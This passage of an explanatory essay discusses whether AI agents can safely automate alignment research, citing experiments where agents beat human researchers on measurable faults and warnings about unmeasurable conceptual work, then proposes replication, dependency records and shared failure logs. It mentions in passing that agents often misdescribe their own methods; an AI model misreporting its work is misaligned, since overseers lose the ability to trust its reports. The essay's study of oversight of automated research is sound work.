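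Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, such as an overall argument that a system is safe, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. He also notes that researchers can restart a failed training run but may not get a second chance after a flawed safety argument. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, goes further, arguing that objective measures such as revenue eventually test AI capabilities, while only fallible human judgment can evaluate alignment.

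Anthropic's researchers have the strongest experimental evidence for optimism. After the project with nine copies of Claude, Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research "is already practical." Chen and colleagues then had agents work on ten faults. For each fault, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. On the seven faults for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one.

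The comparison favored the agents because their best method was the highest scorer of about 150, while the researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. Chen's team doesn't treat this as a direct comparison and limits its claims to faults that existing tests can measure. Its findings are therefore compatible with the warning from Bowkis's group about work that people can't reliably judge.

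The main disagreement is whether success on measurable problems can make it safe to delegate problems that can't be measured. Carlsmith thinks agents could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of judging research, such as planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing whether people with AI help can find them. Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments, but point out that nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task whose results can't be evaluated. Carlsmith's plan seems worth trying, but good results would show only that people can catch the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that early successes could make researchers complacent.

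### What to do before building on a result

The human cases support replicating a finding directly before anyone extends it. Replicating every finding would roughly double the number of experiments, but most findings are never extended. If agents want to extend ten of a week's 200 results, replicating only those ten increases the number of experiments by about 5 percent. If replication catches four out of five false findings, the average number of dependent results in the earlier example falls from 300 to 60.

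To catch errors as well as chance results, the replicating agent should write its own code from the published description, preferably using a different model and fresh data. This costs more than a rerun. For a project like those Kirgis and colleagues studied, it could take another six days and up to $3,000 in model use.

Papers should also record which earlier results their conclusions or designs depend on, separately from the works they merely cite. Formal proofs already do this, since each must name the theorems it uses. OpenAI also made some dependencies clearer when it revised its other manuscripts. Without such a record, someone would have to read all 300 papers in the example to find the ones that depend on the false result. Trained curators take 10 to 20 minutes to map a paper's claims, so at that rate the reading would take 50 to 100 hours. Agents could write the records with little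 effort, but they often misdescribe their own methods, so people would have to check a sample against the code. A missing entry could make a paper that depends on the false result look safe.

Failed attempts should be recorded where later agents will see them, as on Chen's forum. The laboratories that couldn't find Aβ\*56 might have given up on it much sooner if they had known about one another's failures. Storing these reports takes almost no resources, but a poor experiment can steer later agents away from a good idea. Each reported failure should therefore include a test for a known effect of similar size, which requires at least one more run. Sharing results may also make agents think more alike, so an agent replicating a finding should work without access to the forum, even though it will waste some time on mistakes others have already made.
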